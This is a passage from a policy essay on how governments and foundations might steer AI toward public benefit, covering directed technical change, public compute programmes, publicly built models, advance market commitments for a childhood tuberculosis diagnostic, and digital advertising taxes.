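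Both studies count finished products. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins instead studied the biomedical research that drug companies draw on. They used Medicare Part D, which extended prescription drug coverage for older Americans and so enlarged the market for some drugs more than others. They found no effect of market size on research in the decade after the program began. A bigger market may therefore lead companies to finish products that existing science makes possible, without changing the underlying research. If AI works the same way, a promise to buy tuberculosis software would attract developers who can adapt existing image-recognition models. A similar promise would help less with a disease whose biology nobody understands.

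The car industry fits the clean-and-dirty model more closely. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016) sorted car companies' patents from 80 countries into dirty ones, for internal combustion engines, and clean ones, such as those for electric and hybrid vehicles. Companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies that had invented clean technology before also tended to invent more of it, as did those surrounded by other companies' clean inventions. Aghion and colleagues call this path dependence. It supports the model's claim that early pushes have lasting effects, but it also works against a new technology, since most car companies had spent decades on combustion engines.

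### What public research money has returned

Taxes and market size work through profit, but governments can also pay for research directly. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to measure what American taxpayers have gained from such research. They studied funding from 1947 to 2019 at the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each large change. They set aside 46 of the 257 large changes that responded to recessions, inflation or energy shocks, then tracked the economy for 15 years after each of the rest.

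When civilian research increased enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of research, or research capital, by 1%, business productivity barely changed for several years and ended up about 0.2% higher. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the average return on civilian research at 140% to 210%. A rough calculation gives a similar result. They estimate that 1% more government research capital directly raises business output by 0.11%. This capital averaged about 6.6% of GDP. Dividing 0.11 by 0.066 gives 1.67, so another dollar of research capital adds about $1.67 to output each year.

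The results for defence research were inconclusive. Productivity showed no lasting rise within 15 years, and the estimates varied too much to calculate a return. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy limits what other companies can learn, and that increases in defence funding pay mostly for product development rather than basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Measured productivity doesn't include the value of deterring an attack, so the study can't show whether the military money was well spent.

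These results strengthen the case for civilian research funding in general, but they provide little evidence about AI in particular. NASA and the NIH received most of the extra civilian money, and much of it paid for basic research that private companies had little reason to fund. That is quite different from a government paying a commercial developer to adapt a chatbot for schools.

### When the money raises pay instead of output

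Most research spending goes to salaries, and training more researchers takes years. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US wage data to show that scientists' pay rose with federal research spending, especially for specialists close to defence such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Part of each extra dollar therefore went to higher pay for the same work rather than to more research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so the policy crowded out some of their research.

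The supply of researchers to any one field seems to have become less flexible since the mid-1990s. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, linked US patents to the stock-market value they created. When the average patent in a field became 1% more valuable, the number of inventors patenting in that field rose by only 0.14%. This increase fell from 0.17% in 1970–1995 to 0.07% in 1996–2019.

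The computing power that AI developers need is also scarce, as Microsoft's supply delays showed. When researchers and computing are scarce, part of a subsidy goes to higher prices and the rest to more work. Suppose developers spend $6 billion a year on researchers and $4 billion on computing, and a government adds a $1 billion programme that buys the two in the same proportions. Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings 0.5% more researchers, a 1% rise in the price of computing brings 2% more computing, and everyone else keeps spending the same number of dollars. Pay then rises by 6.6% and the price of computing by 3.2%.

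| $ million, valued at the old prices | Researchers | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the programme obtains | 563 | 387 | 950 |
| Work other buyers lose | 369 | 125 | 494 |
| Net addition | 194 | 262 | 456 |

Less than half of the $1 billion buys additional work, and the rest goes to researchers and chip suppliers through higher pay and prices. If suppliers can't provide more computing in the short run, the net addition falls to $194 million. If the supply of researchers is as inflexible as the 0.14 figure suggests, the programme adds about $70 million worth of researchers instead of $194 million. However, the 0.14 figure describes inventors moving between fields, and AI engineers may move more easily.

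The table also shows that the programme does more to steer AI research than to expand it. It obtains $950 million worth of work for the uses it favours, but about half of that work would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Whether that is a loss depends on who those buyers are. Hiring engineers away from a social feed is what the programme's supporters wanted, but patients may gain nothing if the engineers come from a start-up that makes software for clinics. Under the same assumptions, a small programme in a huge market still takes about the same share of its resources from others, even though it raises prices too little for anyone to notice.

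Large companies can make the problem worse. In the model that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fit to the US economy, established companies hire researchers partly to raise the wages that potential rivals must pay, even though the newcomers would use those researchers more productively. The paper recommends taxing established companies and subsidising new ones. By that reasoning, public money for AI does more at universities and new companies than at the developers who already pay the highest salaries. A government can also try to increase the supply of researchers, one of the two options in Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001). But training takes years, so it does little for a programme that has to show results soon.

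### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Some of the researchers a government needs already have their own jobs and interests. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for proposals on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied which scientists applied. Those whose earlier work was close to the topic were much more likely to apply, and the amount of money on offer mattered far less. From their choices, he inferred how much funding it takes to compensate scientists for changing direction.

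It takes a lot of money to change what scientists work on. Persuading a scientist to move by one standard deviation, a small step in practice, required four times as much expected funding. Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For them, the step is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving on to a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. An early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. In a summary for general readers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million for a 30% change of topic, more than any common NIH grant provides.

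The new direction didn't last, either. Winners published more than comparable applicants who had missed out, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. This fits poorly with the idea that a temporary push can have a permanent effect. One explanation is that the grants were too small. A few million dollars can pay a laboratory to work on a topic for a while without making the topic rewarding enough to stay in, whereas the subsidy in the two-sector model continues until the new field can compete. Another is that car companies keep their engineers, machines and suppliers when a project ends, while a scientist has to look for the next grant.

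AI engineers may be cheaper to redirect than biologists, because training a model to read X-rays takes much the same skills as training one to rank videos. But public-benefit projects also need people who understand tuberculosis, crop disease or tax administration, and Myers's results apply better to those specialists. Some of them would have to learn how to work with AI, which a grant that pays only for the finished product does not cover. Myers notes that hardly any major funder pays scientists simply to change direction.

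### Can governments choose a good direction?

Directed technical change matters for AI at work because employers often choose between software that replaces workers and software that makes them more productive. The two are substitutes for the employer, like clean and dirty energy. If a government taxes wages heavily and software lightly, it makes replacing workers cheaper and enlarges the market for software that does so, which developers will then improve further. A government that prefers software that assists workers could change the taxes and fund research on such tools.

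One objection is that officials can't tell which kind of software they are funding. The same software for reading chest X-rays may take work from a radiologist in a rich city and give a district clinic a service it never had. Officials also depend on developers for much of what they know about AI, and a funding programme that takes two years to design may pay for something that a new general-purpose model already does well. Myers makes a related point about science, where researchers usually know best which ideas are promising. Politics also complicates funding decisions. Congress regularly asks the NIH for research on particular diseases, and groups that lobby for that research influence its requests.

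Supporters of steering reply that leaving the choice to others doesn't make it neutral, because investors favour whatever customers will pay for and scientists may favour work that brings them prestige. Governments can also name a problem and let researchers propose solutions, rather than choose projects one by one. The NIH did this after the Zika outbreak of 2016, when it sought a vaccine through a broad call that covered many other dangerous pathogens. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Even lobbying can be informative, since earlier research that Myers cites found more of it for diseases that cause more suffering and offer better scientific prospects.

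The evidence mildly favors the supporters, at least for science. Myers found that targeted grants cost more because scientists are reluctant to change topics, but also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Most of the funding changes behind the high civilian returns also served a specific mission, such as reaching the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. Those returns are averages, though, so they may include expensive failures, and they can't be used to tell whether the same money would have achieved more if scientists had chosen the topics. Governments have the best chance when the goal is clear and they can check whether it has been met, as with "detect tuberculosis in people without a cough" but not "develop AI that benefits society".

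### Where AI differs from clean and dirty energy

The two-sector model assumes that progress in one sector does not directly improve the other. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this a natural assumption for energy, since a better oil rig doesn't make a better solar panel. But AI is a general-purpose technology, one that many sectors use and that improves as they use it. A cheaper method for training language models helps hospitals, armies and social media companies alike. A subsidy for medical AI therefore can't leave engagement-driven AI behind the way a subsidy for solar panels can leave coal behind, because some of what medical developers learn will also improve social media feeds. Shared progress also helps latecomers, since public-benefit uses can start from the best general-purpose model available. A delay may therefore set them back less than it would set back clean energy.

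Different uses of AI also compete less for customers than different sources of electricity do. When a health ministry buys better screening software, Instagram loses no revenue. Medical AI and social media compete mainly for engineers and chips. By contrast, every factory that switches to wind power shrinks the market for coal and makes the next coal invention less profitable. Without that effect, a subsidy can expand public-benefit AI for as long as the money lasts while other uses keep growing.

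In a variant of the model that is closer to AI, researchers can make existing machines either more productive or less polluting, but cannot invent a clean machine to replace them. Subsidies for cleaner technology still work, but the government has to pay them permanently, and they slow growth. Filters that protect teenagers on a social network resemble this case, since they make a product less harmful without replacing it. Their developers will probably need continuing pressure or payment, because the filters never start to pay for themselves.

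A tax on AI is also harder to target than a tax on carbon. A carbon tax works because burning coal releases carbon whoever burns it. The harm a chip does depends on how it is used, so a tax on chips would raise costs for a university hospital as well as for an advertiser. To discourage one use of AI, a government has to tax or restrict that use, or tax the income from it.

The model fits specialised applications better than general-purpose AI. A collection of labelled X-rays from people with tuberculosis, a trial that shows which software works in which clinics, and a nurse who knows how to use it would all greatly help the next tuberculosis project but be of little use to a social media feed. Each makes further work in the same direction cheaper, which is the condition for temporary support to have a lasting effect. A few years of public money could have that effect here, even if it had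 no visible influence on what the next frontier model can do.

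## Paying for public-benefit AI: compute, grants, purchasing and prizes

The largest public programmes for AI mostly pay for computers, although labelled X-rays, clinical trials and trained nurses can keep a field advancing after a subsidy ends. Economists divide the ways governments and foundations can fund AI into push and pull funding. Push funding, such as research grants and free computing, covers a developer's costs in advance, whether or not the work succeeds. Pull funding, such as prizes and promises to buy a finished product, pays only for a result. A start-up with no savings usually needs push funding. Pull funding spares the funder from paying for failures, as long as the funder can tell a good product from a bad one.

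### Public compute in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to chips, data and AI models that their own institutions can't afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The private partners contribute computing time, software and expertise. They include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Kelley, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026).

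The pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total a year later at about 900, across all 50 states. These totals count users rather than discoveries, so they can't show how much of the research would have happened without the pilot.

In 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national web portal, train users and coordinate suppliers. But NSF's rules bar it from using the award to buy or run computers for researchers, or hold competitions for new ones. Computing capacity therefore still depends on what companies donate and what federal agencies fund separately.

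NSF has started two related programmes. One will spend $100 million on regional computing, beginning with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The other provides $83 million for scientific data systems (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). With the operations centre, they total $218 million, about a twelfth of the $2.6 billion that a task force created by Congress recommended in 2023. Older NSF supercomputers add to the supply, but the number of researchers who need them and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*.

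California has a more ambitious plan but has made less progress on it. Its 2025 AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, called for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing service for research that benefits the public. The law assigned the planning to a 14-member consortium that would include representatives of organised labour and public-interest advocates. However, the CalCompute part of the law takes effect only once the state funds it, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack.

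CalCompute dropped out of the state budget during a May 2026 review. An independent group then formed its own consortium with the responsible state agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Manifund's *calcompute framework report research funding* project sought donations to write the report that the law requires by 1 January 2027. So volunteers and donors have taken over work that legislators had assigned to a body with reserved seats for labour and the public.

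In November the state agency proposed paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent safety verifiers. The surcharge would make the industry fund a public alternative, and outside researchers could also use CalCompute to test advanced models. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some Californian colleges are building their own data centres and AI products while still buying from commercial suppliers.

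### Public compute in Europe and Canada

Europe has more public hardware in operation. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union (EU) and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. Its JUPITER machine in Germany is among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of the same class is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC also supports a network of "AI factories", sites that combine a supercomputer with staff who help researchers and start-ups use it.

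The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger, with enough chips to train very large models. The EU opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The planned total is €30 billion, but only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, 2026). The EU hopes matching funds from member states will bring public money to over €10 billion and private investors will add €20 billion (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). If investors do supply two-thirds of the money, they'll expect paying customers, and a hospital or university may get computing time only if the contracts reserve some for it.

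Through its AI Compute Access Fund, Canada pays part of the cloud computing bills of small and medium-sized companies instead of building a computer for them. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government increased the fund from C$300 million to C$1 billion and opened the first new round to health and life sciences. By then the fund had committed over C$118 million to 89 companies, an average of about C$1.3 million each. More than C$880 million remained, and the programme runs until March 2030.

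The fund covers up to 80% of the cost when the cloud provider is owned, operated and governed in Canada, and up to 50% for other eligible providers with sites there. Canadian providers could therefore charge far more than the others without their customers paying more. If a provider that qualifies for the 50% rate quotes C$1 million, the company would pay C$500,000. It would pay the same if a Canadian-owned provider charged C$2.5 million for that work, but the government's share would rise from C$500,000 to C$2 million. Competition among Canadian providers may keep prices well below that level, but their customers have little reason to bargain over the 80% that the government pays.

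### Publicly built models

A government can also pay for the model itself. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and adapt. They published its weights (the numbers a model learns during training), its training code and details of its data. Researchers at the three institutions decided what to build, and Swiss taxpayers paid most of the cost by funding the institutions and their supercomputer.

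The Apertus team trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. Training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, took roughly 6 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2–3 per chip-hour, that would cost $12–18 million before salaries and failed experiments.

A hospital can inspect how Apertus, a public model, was made and run it without sending patient records to a technology company. When it came out, it performed about as well as other fully open models of its size, but well below the best commercial models. Frontier developers have spent far more since then, so the gap has probably grown. A public model can be useful for translation or sorting documents without matching the best commercial models, but it needs money for updates and support after the first release.

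In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the US government should go further and develop its own reusable models. They say it could do this without owning chip factories or data centres. Elected officials could then decide how the models treat privacy, unlicensed data and carbon emissions. Schneier and Sanders reject the cheaper option of licensing a commercial model because the government would have little insight into how the company trained it and little control over what the company did next.

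They concede that political constraints and less competition might make a public developer slower and its models lower in quality, but they think wider access would justify these drawbacks. Their argument was easier to make in 2023, when they put the computing cost of training a competitive model at upwards of $100 million. Apertus shows that a small country can afford a useful public model, but not that a government could keep up with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A public option therefore makes most sense where openness and local control matter more than having the most capable model.

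### Science missions

Governments can also organise computing, data and research around scientific goals. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It directs the US Energy Department to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and apply them to problems in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The White House and the department set the priorities. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

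An executive order can't provide new money; only Congress can. Agencies have therefore described programmes they were already planning as part of the mission. For example, Bruch reports that the NAIRR operations centre is "specifically aligned" with Genesis, but NSF had asked for proposals to run the centre in September 2025, more than two months before Genesis existed. The label may help agencies coordinate and protect their budgets, but counting the centre under both NAIRR and Genesis would overstate what the US spends on AI for science.

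The mission's public benefit also depends on which problems officials choose. The Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear weapons and funds civilian physics, and the order covers national security too. A model that predicts how materials behave under extreme pressure can serve both weapons work and civilian research.

In October 2026, 17 countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a government research agenda for AI. It covers access to data, computing and research integrity (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). An endorsement doesn't fund computing, but agreement on data might still be valuable. If health services shared records under common rules, developers could test medical software on data from patients in several countries without negotiating with each hospital separately.

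### Governments as customers

A government that needs better software can buy it. StateScoop reports that in June 2026 California agreed to a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. Buying a finished product is quick, and the supplier has already paid to develop it. But a discount on a general-purpose assistant does little to encourage the development of products that nobody has made because their users can't pay.

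Britain is trying to buy products at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it launched the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme for British AI companies whose technology is past early research but still unproven (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). Start-ups often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover or cash reserves of larger rivals, so the government will pay some of them upfront. Companies also keep the intellectual property they create.

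Only one of the four competitions is for a service that the public uses directly: software to automate work and coordinate care in the National Health Service (NHS). The other three cover more efficient AI computing, the security of AI agents, and connecting frontier AI to defence systems. The departments that will use the software are involved in choosing it, which should help keep the projects practical. However, none of the competitions had a finished product to judge when they opened, and even if a trial succeeds in one hospital, every other hospital must still decide whether to buy the software.

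Letting companies keep the intellectual property makes the scheme more attractive to them, but the NHS could end up paying twice, first to develop the software and then to use it. The government could avoid this without owning the product by asking for a low fixed price for all NHS hospitals in return for its early funding. Similarly, American law gives the government a free licence to use patented inventions that came from research it funded.

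In October 2026 the British government announced a larger package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It includes £165 million for protection against biological threats. Of this, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect such threats, and the rest will pay for better surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The package also gives £120 million more to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and £130 million to two cybersecurity programmes.

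OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is providing £100 million, so if the companies give the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of cash, because it can't use them to hire a biologist or collect samples. They also probably cost the companies less to provide than the listed price. The arrangement could be awkward for the government, because its AI Security Institute tests models from companies that another government laboratory relies on.

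### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Under the methods described so far, funders mostly pay before anyone knows whether a product will help. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a stated standard. The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the programme began in 2009.

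Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Donors added $3.50 to the price of each early dose, so a company received $7 a dose while it was recovering the cost of its factories. The poor countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a given share of those doses received the same share of the donors' money.

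GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each company to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That paid for a supplement of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million doses, or roughly the first two years of supply. Over ten years, each company would sell 300 million doses at an average price of $4.25, including the supplement. The companies still carried much of the risk, because donors paid the supplement only on doses that countries ordered.

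In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer had helped develop the idea of advance market commitments, so he was not a neutral judge, but the vaccines clearly reached many children. The Serum Institute of India later joined the programme with a third vaccine at $2 a dose.

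Critics question how much of this the commitment achieved. GSK's vaccine won European approval in early 2009, before the programme formally began, and both companies had large markets in rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, argued that the two companies were charging too much for products that had already earned them billions. Kremer and his co-authors reply that the programme was meant largely to get factories built to supply poor countries. They note that the pneumococcal vaccine spread faster there than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The two vaccines differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. There is stronger evidence that a commitment can expand the supply of a nearly finished product than that it can lead to a new invention.

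### A similar commitment for an AI diagnostic

Software that detects tuberculosis in children would be a good candidate for public-benefit funding. More than a million children under 15 fall ill with the disease each year. The World Health Organization (WHO) first recommended software for reading chest X-rays in 2021, but only for people aged 15 and over. Developers know how to build image-recognition software, but the families and clinics that would benefit have little money for a version that works for small children.

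If a developer must spend $20 million to collect the images, adapt the software and run trials, and one attempt in four succeeds, the developer would need to expect $80 million from a success to break even. A donor who wants two competing products would therefore need about $160 million. The amounts in the right-hand column of the table are invented to show how the terms might work.

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Software for childhood tuberculosis |
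|---|---|---|
| Donor money | $1.5 billion | $160 million |
| Supplement | $3.50 on early doses | $4 on the first 40 million X-ray readings |
| Long-term price limit | $3.50 a dose | $1 a reading |
| Main cost to recover | Factories | Data, trials and support for clinics |
| Condition for payment | A country orders an approved vaccine | A clinic that can treat the child uses approved software |
| Quality standard | Protection against specified strains, plus WHO approval | At least 90% of sick children found and 70% of the others cleared |

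Software can do another reading at almost no cost, whereas making more vaccine requires more factory capacity. A developer paid by the reading could therefore profit from scanning healthy children. To prevent this, the donor would have to audit clinics and limit the number of paid readings in each district. A developer might also pass the test with a new general-purpose model after very little extra work, and collect money meant to cover $20 million in costs. The contract could lower the supplement if development turns out to be cheap, but developers would then have less reason to take the risk.

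### Why the quality test is the hard part

The vaccine programme set a fairly clear standard by requiring protection against three named types of pneumococcus that cause much of the disease in poor countries. The older vaccine sold in rich countries lacked two of them, so it did not qualify. The software needs a similar rule, but it is much harder to establish which children have tuberculosis.

Small children carry few of the bacteria and often can't cough up a sample, so laboratory tests miss many cases. Doctors then rely on symptoms, family history and X-rays. If a panel of doctors uses the X-rays to decide which children are ill, the software scores well for agreeing with people who saw the same images. If the trial counts only laboratory-confirmed cases, it will include a larger share of severe ones, which are easier to see. Both methods can make the software look better than it is. Following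 all the children for several months would be more reliable, but slower and more expensive.

The trial also has to be large. Suppose a program finds 87% of sick children, just below the 90% standard. In a trial with 100 sick children, it would have nearly a one-in-four chance of passing by luck. With 400 sick children, the chance falls to about one in 20. If 5% of the children who come to the clinics have tuberculosis, the trial would have to enroll 8,000 children to find 400 cases. If a laboratory can confirm only a third of the cases, it would have to enroll 24,000.

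Developers would also learn to pass the test. A developer that entered the 87% program in five separate trials of 100 sick children would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once. The organisers should therefore limit attempts, keep the test clinics secret and collect fresh images after developers submit their final version. Unlike a dose of vaccine, software may change after approval, so the organisers would also have to decide what happens when a developer updates an approved program. They would have to make a similar decision for when a clinic buys a new X-ray machine.

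Even a program that meets the standard would help some clinics much more than others. Among 1,000 children, 50 of whom have tuberculosis, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 285. In a district where only 10 in 1,000 have the disease, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 297. Staff there would have to do further tests on about 34 children for each case found. A sensible contract would therefore pay only where the disease is common enough and clinics can afford the follow-up tests.

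A prize needs the same kind of test but pays a lump sum when a product passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In 2024, ten years after the competition began, the British Longitude Prize awarded £8 million for a rapid test that helps doctors choose the right antibiotic for a urinary infection. The winner then had to find customers. A prize therefore suits a problem when buyers for the solution already exist or the organisers will give it away. For children's tuberculosis, a smaller prize could pay for a validated set of X-rays that every developer could use, and a purchase commitment could follow once accurate software looked achievable.

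### Philanthropic pledges and payments

Foundations can fund work that governments consider too risky and companies consider unprofitable, but they often announce money that they will spend over many years. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health research and for protecting society from AI's risks, without giving a timetable. At the time, it owned about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it may need to sell some of them to make large grants.

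Its first payments were far smaller. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations from a separate $50 million fund. The Global Fund had already put nearly five times as much, $193 million, into tuberculosis screening in clinics.

In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur and Ford, pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI in areas such as democracy, education, culture and employment. The total combines a shared fund with grants the members make themselves, so some of it may be money they would have given anyway. Much of the work is research and advocacy, which may influence how other people use AI but doesn't provide software to organizations such as clinics.

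In both cases, the foundations' boards decide where the money goes, so they can act quickly but can also change their minds. Schneier and Sanders raise this last objection to relying on non-profit developers, citing OpenAI, which they say had effectively abandoned its non-profit origins.

### Do these programmes subsidise large technology companies?

In a collection of essays, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that public spending on AI tends to benefit the companies that already dominate it. It points out that even public infrastructure depends on the few companies that control the most important chips and cloud services. Its main American example is the NAIRR pilot, in which companies donate resources through a marketplace hosted by NSF. Schneier and Sanders similarly said that the $2.6 billion plan that preceded the pilot would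 largely serve the interests of the biggest technology companies.

A government can buy from a large company without subsidising it, just as a hospital can pay a fair price for electricity without subsidising the power company. The government gives something away when it pays more than it needs to, pays for something the company would have done anyway, or becomes so dependent on one supplier that it can't bargain later. Canada's fund risks overpaying. Donated credits cost taxpayers nothing at the start, but researchers who build their work around one company's tools may become dependent on them and have to pay full price when the credits run out.

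Public ownership gives governments more control over who uses a computer and what they pay. AI Now notes that India's public AI computing service is tiny by the standards of large technology companies but attractive to start-ups, because demand far exceeds supply. Governments that own computers still depend on chip makers, though. JUPITER and the Swiss supercomputer both run on Nvidia chips, and Stan expects the gigafactories to depend on American chips too. Servers also wear out or become outdated within several years, so governments have to find the money to replace them.

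Open licences stop one company from controlling the results of public funding. In June 2026 Britain announced funding to give open-source developers computer access (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). Large companies can also benefit from open models and data, but the licence keeps them from charging everyone else for access. An essay for Project Syndicate gives the example of GPS. The US military built it and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. After the government improved civilian access, companies developed navigation and logistics services that the military had never planned.

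The same essay calls for public funding to come with profit sharing, high labour standards and greater openness. *Public AI* (2024), by the Public AI Network, which promotes publicly controlled AI, instead proposes that public AI should be affordable to everyone, answer to the public and remain available permanently. Apertus comes closer to meeting these criteria than credits that expire, but it still depends on continued funding.

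Such conditions work only if companies want the money enough to accept them. A £100 million scheme matters far more to a start-up than to a company with tens of billions in revenue, so strict terms could drive away large suppliers or burden the small ones that the scheme was meant to help. Governments will probably achieve more with a few conditions that an honest supplier can easily meet. Canada could refuse to subsidise prices above what unsubsidised customers pay, and the British lab could insist on keeping its data and software compatible with other companies' models.

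## Taxes, conditions and refusals that make military and engagement-driven AI less attractive

Grants and public purchasing don't reduce the profits from social feeds and weapons, and the companies that earn those profits compete with a tuberculosis project for the same engineers. A government can reduce the profits with taxes, product rules or conditions on its aid. Companies can also refuse work, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the Pentagon demanded the right to use its Claude model for any lawful purpose.

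### A 50% tax on digital advertising

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50% tax on a company's annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. The tax would begin with revenue earned in the United States and exempt subscription income. They aim to change how platforms earn money, not to fund the government. They argue that platforms paid by advertisers promote outrage, envy and hate speech because these hold users' attention. They expect AI to make the problem worse by helping companies tailor advertisements and feeds to each person.

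They tax revenue instead of profit because multinational companies can move profit on paper to countries with low taxes. Taxing revenue also discourages investment in holding users' attention. For example, a social network with 100 million American users, each worth $200 a year in advertising, earns $20 billion a year. The $200 is somewhat less than Facebook earned per user in the United States and Canada in 2023. If a better AI model raises viewing time by 0.37%, the gain that Snapchat's engineers reported, and advertising revenue rises in proportion, the model brings in another $74 million a year. If the model costs $50 million a year to run, it makes a profit of $24 million. A 50% revenue tax would leave only $37 million, less than the running cost, so the company would drop the model. A 50% profit tax would let the company deduct the cost first, leaving a profit of $12 million.

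Paul Romer, another economist, proposed a similar tax in 2021 that starts at $5 billion and rises in steps. On that year's figures, Google and Facebook would have faced top rates of around 60%. Acemoglu and Johnson say that Romer mainly wanted to shrink the largest platforms, whereas they want every sizeable company to stop relying on advertising. They argue that users would be no better off if regulators split Meta into three companies that all sold advertisements. According to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax*, Romer also wanted to move platforms toward subscriptions, so the two plans may differ more in their thresholds than in their aims.

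Subscription services still compete for attention. Netflix builds AI recommendation systems because people cancel a service they have stopped watching. But Netflix earns nothing extra when a subscriber who would have stayed anyway watches for another hour, while Instagram can sell more advertisements for each extra hour people spend on it. A more serious drawback of subscriptions is that some people can't afford services they now use for free.

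### Who pays the existing digital taxes

Governments have tried much smaller taxes. France charges large digital companies 3% of certain revenues, Britain charges 2%, and Austria charges 5% on digital advertising. Google responded by adding a surcharge to advertisers' bills of 2% for ads shown in Britain and 5% for ads shown in Austria. Amazon raised its fees for sellers in Britain and France. Before the French tax began, a study that the technology industry paid for, by Deloitte's French tax firm, predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large technology companies only 5%.

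Google bills advertisers for the surcharges but may still bear the cost itself. It sells most advertisements by auction, so an advertiser with a fixed budget may respond to a 2% surcharge by bidding about 2% less. Invoices don't show this adjustment, so the surcharges alone can't establish who ends up worse off.

A 50% tax might fall more heavily on the platforms than those surcharges suggest. If showing an advertisement costs a company c, a tax at rate t on the price has the same effect on the most profitable price as raising the cost to c/(1 − t). A 50% tax is therefore equivalent to doubling the cost. If an advertisement sells for $1 and costs 2 cents to show, the price hardly changes and the platform loses nearly half its revenue. This assumes that the platform already charges the most profitable price and that advertisers have nowhere better to go.

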